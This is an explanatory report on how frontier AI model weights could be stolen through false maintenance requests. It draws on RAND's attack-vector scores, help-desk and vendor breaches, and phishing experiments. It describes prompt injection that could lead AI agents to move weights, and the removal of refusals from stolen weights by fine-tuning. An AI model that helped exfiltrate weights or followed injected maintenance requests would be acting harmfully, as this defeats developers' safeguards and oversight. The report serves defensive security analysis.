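# Maintenance pretexts and the theft of AI model weights: evidence and defences

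## Model weights, routine maintenance and false requests

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. When someone types a question into a chatbot, computers combine the words with billions of these numbers to work out an answer. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the company that made it. Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, therefore try to keep the files inside their own systems. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of the systems meant to hold it.

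A thief might steal model weights by exploiting a software flaw, bribing an employee, taking a disk, or simply asking and giving a plausible reason. A pretext is a false story or identity that makes a request seem legitimate. A maintenance pretext presents the request as routine technical work, such as an upgrade, a backup, a migration to new machines or a support call from a supplier. It is a kind of social engineering, which means gaining access by deceiving people.

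### Why a stolen copy escapes its safeguards

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, is the main public study of weight theft. It focuses on weights because they condense everything that goes into training. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Those prices are old now, but a thief exploits the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running one. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, which the report says an attacker might be able to infer from the weights.

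Two years later, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compared weights with the research know-how behind them. A stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen training recipe is of little use to someone who lacks the chips, data and engineers to follow it. A frontier model's files run to terabytes and need specialised hardware to run at a useful speed, so a typical hobbyist's laptop would not be enough. A state, a company or a well-funded criminal group can rent or buy that hardware.

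Many of a commercial model's safeguards run on the developer's servers, separately from the weights. The servers check users' identities, log conversations, limit the number of queries and screen requests for dangerous content using programs called classifiers. According to the commentary site ai.rud.is (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from Claude developer Anthropic, have identical weights, but Fable 5 ships with broader blocking classifiers. Someone who copied the weight file would not get those classifiers.

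Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and the effects of that training are stored in the weights. But anyone who holds a copy can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) to gradually remove the refusals, without anyone monitoring them. The developer cannot recall the copy or switch it off.

### Where the copies are, and who works on them

A developer rarely has just one copy to guard. RAND's researchers considered five environments that need protection:

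- training itself;
- research on trained models, such as fine-tuning;
- internal deployment, for the company's own staff;
- the public API, the interface through which customers send queries and get answers back;
- on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model.

Customers of a public API never receive the model's weights, but the machines that process their requests must hold a copy. In an on-premises deployment, the customer's own machines also hold a copy.

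Developers can also end up with copies of the weights that nobody planned to keep. During training, engineers save checkpoints, snapshots of the weights that let them resume after a fault, and some of these stay on disk after training ends. A researcher may make a temporary copy and forget it, or a team may keep a backup that the security staff don't know about. The RAND researchers treated such copies as a separate route to theft, because the security around the main copy doesn't protect them.

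Routine maintenance legitimately involves all of this. An upgrade replaces the software or hardware that runs the model. New serving software has to load the weights again, and new chips can require engineers to rewrite the files in another number format or split them differently across processors. Backups put checkpoints in a second place so that one failure does not destroy weeks of training. In a migration, engineers move the weights to another cluster, data centre or cloud provider, and two full copies exist for a while. Vendor support brings in outsiders. The RAND researchers mentioned experts who help configure servers, specialists who manage cloud spending and contractors who handle security alerts.

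Maintenance work needs broad access because backup programs must be able to read every file they copy, and migration tools must read at one end and write at the other. Some staff, who may work in operations or the legal department, also hold what experts interviewed by RAND's researchers called "break glass" access, for instance to all the relevant encryption keys, so that they can act in an emergency or meet a legal demand. The researchers were particularly worried about this access because it bypasses many defences at once and because some of the departments that hold it have little technical expertise.

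Maintenance is also done under time pressure, because customers expect the service to work at all hours, a security patch is urgent, or the contract on an old data centre is about to expire. Systems that normally require several approvals often keep a quicker path for urgent cases. RAND's researchers warned that an organisation in a hurry to restore a critical service may bypass its own defences and even connect debugging equipment to a system that should stay isolated. Their strictest security level forbids this, even if the outage lasts longer.

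The researchers saw the size of frontier weights as one of the defender's few natural advantages, because copying them out takes time and ought to be easier to notice. But a very large copy made from a privileged account looks normal during a backup or a migration.

### Two targets for the same false story

A maintenance pretext can be aimed at staff, such as an administrator, a help-desk worker, a contractor or a researcher with a copy of the model. The attacker may ask them to give a password, approve something, change settings or move data. The person who complies need not be disloyal or even especially careless. The RAND researchers noted that much of the risk from insiders comes from people who mean no harm.

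The other target is an AI agent, a model that acts through tools, such as by running commands, editing files or sending messages. An agent that helps to run a computing cluster may hold some of the same permissions as a human administrator. Someone could make the false request to the agent directly, or place it in a document, ticket or web page that the agent reads. The second method is a form of prompt injection, which means planting text that an agent then follows as an instruction. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed internal AI tools as an emerging route for leaks. They were concerned that a coding assistant with wide access might show restricted know-how to staff who lack permission to see it. This differs from an agent moving weights, but both problems start with an AI system that has too much access.

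### RAND's map of attacks, attackers and defences

RAND's researchers listed 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways to get closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Four vectors involve running unauthorised code, four compromise existing credentials, four undermine the access control system and three bypass it. Five are specific to AI. Three give unusual access to data or networks, seven involve physical access, three go through the supply chain and five use human intelligence, meaning espionage methods such as bribery and extortion. The researchers normally included a vector because there was evidence of its real-world use. Without that evidence, they included it if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several vouched for cases that never became public.

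The researchers then graded attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation. They called the grades operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5.

| Attacker capacity | Roughly comparable to | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely to stop amateurs |
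| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely to stop most such efforts |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3: likely to stop syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4: likely to stop most such operations |
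| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of them |

In 2024 the researchers judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5.

For false maintenance requests, the step from SL2 to SL3 probably matters most, because SL3 covers insider threats and SL2 does not. The researchers pointed out that measures against a disloyal employee also hinder an outsider who poses as an employee. That includes someone who pretends to be a colleague from the infrastructure team.

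The maintenance pretext has no entry of its own among the 38 vectors. It cuts across several of them, some more neatly than others.

Social engineering is the attack vector that most clearly fits a maintenance pretext. RAND's researchers described it as cheap and low-risk for the attacker, and noted that slightly more advanced versions defeat the most common forms of multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Less secure copies of the weights are also relevant, because backups and migrations create them. Another vector is the compromise of a vendor that already has access to sensitive data or systems. An attacker can also exploit that relationship by posing as the vendor.

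The researchers used "organisationally approved access" for cases in which some or all of an organisation's leaders knowingly cooperate, perhaps for payment. The term does not cover an approver who believes a false story. The neighbouring entry, organisational leverage attacks, covers an organisation that someone has coerced or fooled, as when an investor promotes a partnership that gives a third party legitimate access. That is closer to a maintenance pretext, though it works through contracts and board-level decisions.

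Another entry covers alternative access schemes, including the quick path for urgent requests. There is also an entry on direct physical access, where the researchers observed that maintenance and support workers often already have permission to enter the room.

The framework does not cover deceived AI agents well. Its nearest entry is prompt-triggered code execution, in which an attacker words an input so that a model runs code it should not. The researchers left out prompt injection unrelated to code execution because they considered it unlikely to be part of a weight theft. That was reasonable in 2024, but it is harder to justify now that agents can copy files and change permissions with tools their owners gave them.

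### How the experts scored the attacks

RAND's researchers published a feasibility score from 1 to 5 for each vector and each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
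| Less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Organisationally approved access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Alternative access schemes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Direct physical access | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Prompt-triggered code execution | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Social engineering is one of only three vectors, out of 38, that scored a 3 for amateur attackers. The other two are attacks on out-of-date software and the use of exposed credentials. Because of how the researchers produced the scores, a 3 does not mean that an amateur with $1,000 has about an even chance of using social engineering to steal a frontier developer's weights.

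The researchers interviewed 32 experts according to their methods chapter, or 31 according to their conclusion. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security posts. The rest were government security personnel, industry specialists, independent AI experts and two authorities on insider threats. The researchers first asked for estimates, then invited corrections to tentative scores, and finally held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so each published score is a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. The researchers rejected any claim that an attack was infeasible if documented cases contradicted it.

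The experts had to imagine an average technology company with SL1 defences, which are much weaker than one would hope to find around frontier weights. They also had to count an attack as successful if it contributed directly to stealing the weights, even if several more steps remained. Tricking an employee into revealing a password that brings the attacker one stage nearer would therefore count as a success. Each score is for the most capable attacker in its class. Social engineering here includes every kind of deceptive message and call, so we can't use the scores to work out how well maintenance stories in particular succeed, or whether they work better than a fake invoice.

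The scores also do not combine into a probability of theft. Each refers to one operation against one target, and attackers can try again. If an attack had a 30 per cent chance of success and five attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because they face the same defences and a failed one may alert staff, but nobody has the data to say how far that lowers the figure.

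The experts' scores differed little for the digital categories, which include social engineering and less secure copies, but differed widely for supply chains and human intelligence, which include vendors and organisational leverage. On the AI-specific vectors, the experts agreed mainly that they were uncertain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put similar questions to 20 experts in 2025 and again found social engineering feasible for even the weakest attackers. This is mild support at best, because the asset was research know-how, which can leak in a conversation, and two of the authors had also worked on the 2024 study.

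### Whether it has happened

Searches of news coverage and company disclosures up to early December 2026 found no public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights through a maintenance pretext, though such searches cannot be exhaustive. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. National security experts told RAND's researchers that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and a victim whose files are still in place may not know that someone has copied them.

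However, RAND researchers found in 2024 that the weights of leading models had permanently leaked at least once, and perhaps twice. The first leak was in early 2023, when Meta began giving the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted them online for anyone to download. The second was in January 2024, when a model from the French company Mistral that performed nearly as well as GPT-4 appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

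In both cases the developer deliberately gave the weights to outsiders, and the files then spread beyond the intended recipients. No public evidence suggests that anyone invented a backup or posed as a technician. The two leaks are evidence of the danger of giving copies to many recipients, but they provide almost no information about how a developer's own staff would respond to a false request.

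Two incidents at Anthropic in 2026 came nearer in one respect, because they involved access that should not have existed. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that an unauthorised group had been using the company's Claude Mythos model, partly because one member was a third-party contractor for Anthropic. Fortune did not mention any copying of the model's weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, drawing on the company's risk report, described an access path that stayed open for several weeks and exposed Mythos Preview for roughly two of them, though nobody took any weights.

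Distillation produces an imitation of a stronger model by training another model on its answers. It is often called model theft, but the original weights stay on the developer's servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September three American security agencies made similar accusations against six firms based in China.

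## Documented breaches through IT support, backups and suppliers

No frontier developer is publicly known to have lost weights to a false maintenance request, so the nearest evidence comes from companies that lost other data, such as customer records, source code or backups. Most of the accounts come from victims, police and security agencies, or firms that sell defences against such attacks, and courts have examined very little of this evidence.

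### Resetting an employee's login

Help desks must be able to restore access for employees who forget passwords or lose phones. An impostor who persuades a help desk to restore access to someone else's account gets a working login without exploiting a software flaw.

Scattered Spider is the criminal group best known for this. SecurityWeek's *Help Desk at Risk* described it as a decentralised collective, often made up of teenagers and young men from online communities. It first made headlines in 2023 with attacks on casino companies, including MGM Resorts, which told investors the disruption had cost it about $100 million. Later targets included the British retailers Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods, according to ITPro's *The Scattered Spider ransomware group is infiltrating Slack and Microsoft Teams*. British police arrested four suspects in July 2025 and the attacks slowed, though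 SecurityWeek warned that the lull might be temporary.

The main official account is *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory by the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and their counterparts in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. The agencies revised it on 29 July 2025, using investigations as recent as that June. The advisory describes two kinds of impersonation. In the older kind, someone from the Scattered Spider group poses as the company's IT staff and tries to get a password or one-time login code from an employee, or to have the employee install remote-access software. The 2025 revision added a second kind, in which the caller poses as an employee and asks the help desk to reset a password or move the account's multifactor authentication to a new device. Multifactor authentication is little protection against the second kind of call, because the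 help desk can move it to a device the caller controls.

The agencies found that the callers gather personal details beforehand from social media, leaked databases and commercial search tools. A help desk that asks for a manager's name is therefore mostly testing the caller's research. The group also targets the outside contractors that run help desks for large companies. The contractors' staff may serve thousands of people they have never met, so they can't recognise callers by voice.

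Once inside, members of the group have looked for backups, source code and documents showing where the company keeps its passwords. They have copied large volumes of data from victims' accounts with Snowflake, a cloud data service, and have sometimes demanded money without encrypting anything. The agencies also found that members joined victims' incident-response calls, probably to learn how the security team was hunting them. This is especially worrying during a recovery, when staff restore systems and reissue passwords under pressure and may not know everyone on the call.

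To limit the damage, the agencies recommended phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, controls on which programs can run, and offline backups stored separately and tested regularly. The backup advice suits a retailer facing ransomware better than an AI developer, because a retailer mainly fears losing the use of its data, while an extra copy of a developer's weights is also another copy to protect from theft.

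Torsten George argued in SecurityWeek that companies leave help desks out of their layered defences because they see them as internal and trustworthy. George is chief marketing officer of a security company and has a commercial interest in that diagnosis, but it fits Clorox's account of its own breach.

Clorox, the American bleach maker, used the IT services company Cognizant to run its help desk from 2013 to 2023. A cyberattack disrupted Clorox's business in August 2023, and it sued Cognizant in a California state court in July 2025. According to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification*, Cognizant's staff were supposed to verify callers through Clorox's own identity system and notify the relevant people after any reset. Clorox alleges that a criminal posing as an employee got past all the identity checks twice in one day, and that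 the staff gave out passwords and reset multifactor authentication.

*Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal, noted that Clorox's suit against Cognizant includes three partial call transcripts, which allegedly show support staff complying without even asking for an employee number. Clorox puts the damage at $380 million, including about $50 million for remedial work, and attributes the rest to its inability to ship products. It also accuses Cognizant of hampering the clean-up by failing to deactivate certain accounts and to restore data properly.

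Cognizant rejects the blame. Its spokesman Jeff DeMarrais told CRN that Clorox had hired the company for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it "reasonably performed", and that Clorox's own security was inept (*Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*). His statement did not discuss the calls.

*Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reported in March that a judge had dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed. The ruling did not establish that Cognizant's staff skipped the checks or that the lapse caused $380 million in losses. Clorox is seeking that amount in damages, before any punitive award. It probably overstates Clorox's losses after insurance, since the company's quarterly results mention insurance recoveries for the cyberattack (Clorox, 2026).

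Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist not involved in the case, told Reuters that a fair judgment would need the full transcripts. She said that if the caller really only had to ask, that was negligence, not social engineering. When a caller defeats an identity check, the company needs a better check. But according to Clorox, staff could complete a reset without using the existing check. In that case, better questions would not have helped, and the reset system would have had to block resets until the check was complete.

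### Approving a tool that looks familiar

A second group of callers wanted employees to connect a program to company data. Many businesses keep customer records with Salesforce, an American software company. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) described a series of thefts from these systems. The criminals, whom Google tracks as UNC6040, phoned employees and posed as IT support, often targeting English-speaking branches of multinational companies. In every case Google observed, they got in by manipulating people, not by exploiting a flaw in Salesforce.

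FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) dated the calls back to October 2024. The callers commonly contacted customer-support centres, claimed to be dealing with a company-wide connection problem and said they were closing an automatically generated ticket. This is a maintenance pretext in almost pure form. The employee was asked to help with a repair, and the "repair" gave a stranger access to the customer database. <br>

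Employees approved a "connected app", a program with permission to read the company's Salesforce data. It was often an altered version of Data Loader, Salesforce's own tool for importing and exporting records in bulk. In some cases the thieves had renamed it to match their support story, so employees could not tell from the name on the approval screen what the program did.

When someone approves a connected app, Salesforce issues it a token, which the app uses instead of a password. The FBI warned that this bypasses many usual defences. The app can collect data without a new multifactor check each time, and resetting the employee's password does not cancel the token. Because Salesforce issued the token, the app's activity can also look like a trusted supplier's.

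No one checked the approval a second time. Google advised companies to let only a few trusted administrators authorise new apps, to keep a list of approved ones, and to restrict the permission that allows bulk export. It also recommended limiting the network addresses from which people and apps can connect, and setting up automatic alerts or blocks for large downloads. It still recommended multifactor authentication everywhere, but acknowledged that a caller may talk an employee into completing the prompt.

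In at least one intrusion, monitoring helped the victim notice the thief and revoke access after only about 10 per cent of the data had been retrieved. In another, the thieves extracted entire tables. Some victims heard nothing until months later, when extortionists demanded payment in bitcoin within 72 hours.

In June 2025, the month Google published its warning, the same group broke into one of the company's own corporate Salesforce systems in a similar attack. The system held contact details and notes on small and medium businesses. By its own account, Google cut off the thieves' access after a short time, and the information they took was basic and largely public. The case shows that this kind of campaign can reach the business systems of a frontier AI developer, but nothing in Google's account suggests that the thieves got near model weights.

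Criminals were still using false tickets a year later. *From a Fake IT Ticket to Scattered Spider*, published by the security company Bridewell in July 2026, describes a call to an employee's personal mobile phone. The caller asked for help closing a support ticket. The employee found no such ticket in the company's system and tried to send the caller to the official service desk. The caller resisted, and the employee eventually tried to open an outside website. Security software blocked the page before the employee could enter a password, and Bridewell saw no sign of a successful compromise.

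The employee had made two sensible checks, and both pointed to fraud, but there was no rule that a failed check ends the conversation. Bridewell recommended treating a missing ticket as a reason to alert security. It also recommended considering a mandatory call back through a known internal number whenever someone claiming to be from IT support calls a personal phone.

Bridewell linked the site to more than 100 others, apparently built with a phishing kit that several criminal groups share. It thought Scattered Spider, or an affiliate using similar infrastructure, was most likely responsible, but cautioned that this was not proof of who made the call. Its list of apparent targets includes 1Password, which makes a password manager, and Jumio, which sells identity checks, but no frontier AI developer. A breach at either kind of company could affect its customers. However, a lookalike website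 shows only that someone prepared an attack, not that anyone at the targeted company was deceived.

### Backups, tokens and keys in other hands

In 2022, a thief copied a backup of customers' encrypted password vaults from cloud storage used by LastPass, a password manager. In its disclosures of December 2022 and March 2023, LastPass said that only four engineers had access to the keys needed for the backups. The thief obtained the keys by compromising one engineer's home computer. The theft involved no known maintenance pretext.

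Restricting the keys to four people was not enough, because one of the four could reach the keys from a poorly protected machine. The thief was active in the cloud storage for more than two months. LastPass said investigators at first found it hard to tell the theft from legitimate work because the thief used an engineer's valid credentials. The company later replaced privileged credentials, tightened its cloud storage settings, and added logging and alerts. In December 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, fined the company's British arm about £1.2 million for security failings. The regulator's finding is firmer evidence than the allegations in the Clorox suit.

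Of these cases, the LastPass breach is the most similar to weight theft in what the thief could do afterwards. Someone with a copy of an encrypted vault can keep guessing its master password without contacting LastPass's servers, and the company cannot withdraw the copy. Customers could at least change the passwords stored in the vault, whereas a developer has no equivalent remedy for stolen weights.

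Suppliers' access to a company's systems often stays open when nobody is using it. In August 2025, a group that the FBI calls UNC6395 used stolen tokens from Salesloft Drift, an AI chatbot that businesses can connect to Salesforce. The tokens gave the group access to companies' customer data, though employees at those companies had not taken a suspicious call or approved anything new. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token, which ended this access. The FBI advised companies to review all their outside integrations and replace the associated keys and tokens.

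In April 2026, contractors at some of Anthropic's outside vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that gives its holder access to models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The vendors supply people who converse with Anthropic's models and rate their answers. The contractors used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, The Next Web reported, then contained the incident within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

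Anthropic says that nobody took weights or reached customer data. The key let the contractors send queries to a model but didn't give them its files. That separation worked, but the key opened more models than the contractors' work required, contrary to the principle of least privilege (giving each person only the access their task needs). The other failure was that the warning came from outside, after the route had been open for several weeks.

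This may be the unauthorised use of Mythos that Fortune reported in April. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic said at the time that it had no indication of activity beyond the vendor's environment. The timing and the contractor connection match, but neither the press reports nor the later accounts of the risk report confirm that the same people were involved.

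Roughly 50,000 people had access through the vendor platforms, and the vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted those people. Anthropic also disclosed in the risk report that its previous one, in February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

### What carries over to model weights

Most of the attackers in these cases are the kind Anthropic says its weight security should stop. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the risk report, the company's protections are meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws. Scattered Spider and UNC6040 are criminal groups, so their methods are a fair test of that standard.

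Identity resets are the most directly relevant to weight theft. Anthropic's listed controls include hardware security keys, small login devices that resist phishing. But staff lose keys, and if an ordinary help desk can replace one after a phone call, the protection is only as good as the help desk's procedure. The list in ai.rud.is does not cover how staff replace a lost key. A developer could require in-person checks before resetting access to the few accounts that can reach weights, and accept that an engineer may sometimes be locked out for a day.

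Thefts like the Salesforce ones could also happen at AI developers, because they need tools that copy very large files. Anthropic restricts which programs can run, which should stop an unapproved version of a familiar tool. The restriction is less useful when an authorised employee runs the genuine tool for a false reason. Someone then has to check the transfer itself, including where the files are going and whether the system's owner knows about it.

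Supplier access may be the hardest problem to remove. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post about the company's safety policy, argues that a developer's weights can be no more secure than the computing companies that host them. This is a reasonable starting point, since a host's staff maintain the machines that run the models, but it is too strong as a general rule. Encryption and hardware isolation can keep those staff from reading the machines' contents. How far the argument applies depends on whether these measures protect the weights while the model is running, not only in storage. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, responded to the post, and its author was unsure what to make of the response.

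### Where the comparison breaks down

In the Salesforce cases, deceiving one employee could be enough to expose a database. Model weights should be harder to steal. In May 2025 Anthropic said that its security measures included two-party authorisation and change management, a formal process for reviewing and recording changes to systems. A second person would then also have to approve a false request, which is an obstacle unless that person approves requests out of habit. Weight files are also much larger than files of contact details, so limits on outgoing traffic protect them better.

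Part of a model's weights is also worth much less to a thief than part of a customer database. Someone who steals a tenth of a company's customer records can sell them or use them for extortion, but a tenth of a model's weights will not run as a working model. An alarm that comes after 10 per cent of the data has gone is therefore a partial failure for a Salesforce customer, but could be close to a complete success for an AI developer, provided the developer stops the transfer and the thief cannot get the rest later.

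The financial losses in these breaches are also a poor guide to the harm from weight theft. Most of the losses that Clorox claims came from products it could not ship. A developer whose weights were copied could keep serving customers without interruption, and the harm would come from what the new holder did with the model.

The thieves' motives affect which cases become public. Extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid, so even a company that missed the theft eventually learns of it. Someone who wanted to run a stolen model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The public record therefore probably overrepresents thefts of customer data for extortion compared with secret thefts of other data.

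These cases also cannot show how often false requests work, because that requires knowing how many people received one as well as how many complied. Companies rarely announce that an employee hung up on a suspicious caller, and Bridewell's blocked attempt became public largely because a security firm had investigated it.

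## How often staff comply with false requests in experiments

Unlike breach reports, experiments record how many people received each false request. Most study phishing, social engineering by written message, usually email. An employer sends its staff harmless imitations and records who falls for them. A few experiments study vishing, social engineering by voice call. The results are hard to compare directly because some researchers count clicks on a link, others count passwords handed over, and others ask people what they would do.

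### Emails that claim to come from IT

The best recent evidence on which pretexts work comes from UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. Each employee received one email per round and failed if they clicked the link. Staff knew their employer ran such exercises, but not when the next one would come.

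The organisation used ten different emails, and the failure rates varied enormously.

| Story in the email | Employees who received it | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| IT security has suspended your account | 4,931 | 1.8% |
| IT support has found that your password was stolen | 12,720 | 1.9% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits is approaching | 14,691 | 7.6% |
| Someone has shared a document | 15,683 | 9.0% |
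| A doctor has shared a file for review | 18,438 | 9.2% |
| A document is waiting for review in DocuSign | 23,526 | 9.6% |
| The building evacuation plan has changed | 17,359 | 10.3% |
| You have a speeding ticket | 17,676 | 18.6% |
| There is a new dress code | 4,954 | 27.7% |
| The vacation and sick leave policy has changed | 17,923 | 30.8% |

The two emails that claimed to come from IT drew far fewer clicks than the rest. They are also the closest to a maintenance pretext, since the organisation did not try a story about a software update, a backup or a migration. People may have learned to distrust alarming messages about their accounts, but differences in the emails' wording, supposed sender and importance to the reader could also explain the result. Of the two emails about staff benefits, one drew four times as many clicks as the other, so a story's topic is a poor guide to its success.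 These results therefore don't show whether a calmly worded notice about planned maintenance would do better than a security alarm.

Pretexts about accounts were somewhat more successful at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two password-themed exercises there in 2024, 5.3 per cent of 3,652 scientific staff and 7.0 per cent of 2,607 other staff clicked. A similar email in the study's own experiment had a click rate of 4.1 per cent.

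An earlier experiment did include a maintenance story. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun of ETH Zurich worked with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. From July 2019 to October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. One of the stories told people to move their email account to a new system. The main analysis pooled the eight emails, so the results do not show how well the migration story worked.

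The researchers recorded clicks and what they called dangerous actions, such as typing a password into the linked site or enabling active content in an attachment. Staff clicked on 5.7 per cent of the emails and took a dangerous action on 4.1 per cent. The second figure may be slightly too high, because the company did not check whether the passwords were real.

Those rates are per email, and the share of staff fooled at least once rises over time. By the end of the 15 months, 32 per cent of the employees had clicked at least once and 25 per cent had taken at least one dangerous action. At UC San Diego Health, the share who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7 per cent after the first month to 56 per cent after the eighth. Hundreds of people there avoided the first seven emails and clicked on the last one.

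None of these experiments tested the engineers who look after model weights. Lain and colleagues thought their results would hold for other large companies but were unsure about firms full of IT specialists. Their data help little with that question, because they grouped IT staff with marketing and accounting staff as office workers who used computers all day. This group did not differ significantly from people who rarely used a computer in how many emails they fell for. Employees who used a single program for repetitive work, such as shop staff, fell for more emails than the others did.

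### Messages and calls made by AI

Phishers once had to research each target by hand to write personal messages. AI models can now do this cheaply, at about three US cents per message in the Braunschweig experiment. Czybik and colleagues had AI models write to 3,310 employees using public information about them, and 10.0 per cent clicked. Generic emails had lower click rates, at 3.7 per cent when AI wrote them and 4.1 per cent when a person did. A researcher with phishing expertise also sent personal emails to 100 employees; 99 of the emails arrived and 24 drew a click.

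Among comparable recipients, AI personalisation probably came closer to doubling the click rate than to the almost threefold gain that Czybik and colleagues describe. Most of the people who received generic emails had no public information online, and they seem to have been less likely to click on any email. Small comparison groups of people who did have public information clicked on the generic emails between 3.3 and 7.6 per cent of the time.

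The rates were also lower because the university had told staff that an exercise was coming and the researchers used open models that they could run on their own hardware. They regard their figure as a lower bound on what stronger models could achieve. The 24 per cent rate for hand-written emails suggests that higher rates are possible, though it comes from one expert's work and fewer than 100 delivered messages.

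People with the most public information were about half as likely to click on the personalised emails as those with less. When the models had more material, they reused fewer specific details and strayed from the person's actual work. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when 180 American workers judged AI-written phishing emails. Details that matched someone's job made a message more believable, while wrong or vague ones revealed it as phishing.

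Francia and colleagues tested fake emails with four levels of workplace detail. With each extra level, the odds that someone said they would click rose by 28 per cent, so the odds at the top level were about twice those at the bottom (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). The participants knew that every email was fake, and what people say they would do is weak evidence of what they actually do. Among people who would not click, reporting the email became less common as the detail increased, and simply deleting it became more common. Well-researched false requests may therefore deceive more staff and prompt fewer warnings, and the second effect may matter more for defenders.

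*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports much higher rates for spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its recipient, in an experiment with 101 people. The click rate was 12 per cent for a control group, 54 per cent for emails by human experts, 54 per cent for fully automated emails and 56 per cent when a person helped the AI. With about 25 people per group, the margin of error on each figure is close to 20 percentage points. The gap between tailored and control emails is too large to be due to chance, but the identical rates for AI and human experts could easily be a coincidence.

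*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a larger experiment covering roughly 9,000 employees of a large public university, also found that AI-written emails were as effective as human-written ones. It tested a different kind of email, lateral phishing, in which the message appears to come from inside the organisation. That is relevant to maintenance pretexts, which often depend on seeming to come from a colleague.

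Filters may not stop such messages. At Braunschweig, the university's commercial spam filter and threat management system flagged only one of 3,949 emails. Results were more encouraging in a companion test to the 101-person experiment, where the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 381 emails with 97 per cent accuracy and no false alarms. But a few hundred test emails are a much easier setting than a company's entire inbox, where even a tiny false alarm rate blocks real work.

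AI can also make the phone call. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants listened to recordings of vishing calls and judged which voices were artificial. They did worse than chance, although many were confident in their answers. They tended to take hesitations and breathing sounds as signs of a human, and some mistook flat human voices for machines. Relying on staff to notice a synthetic voice is therefore a weak defence for a help desk.

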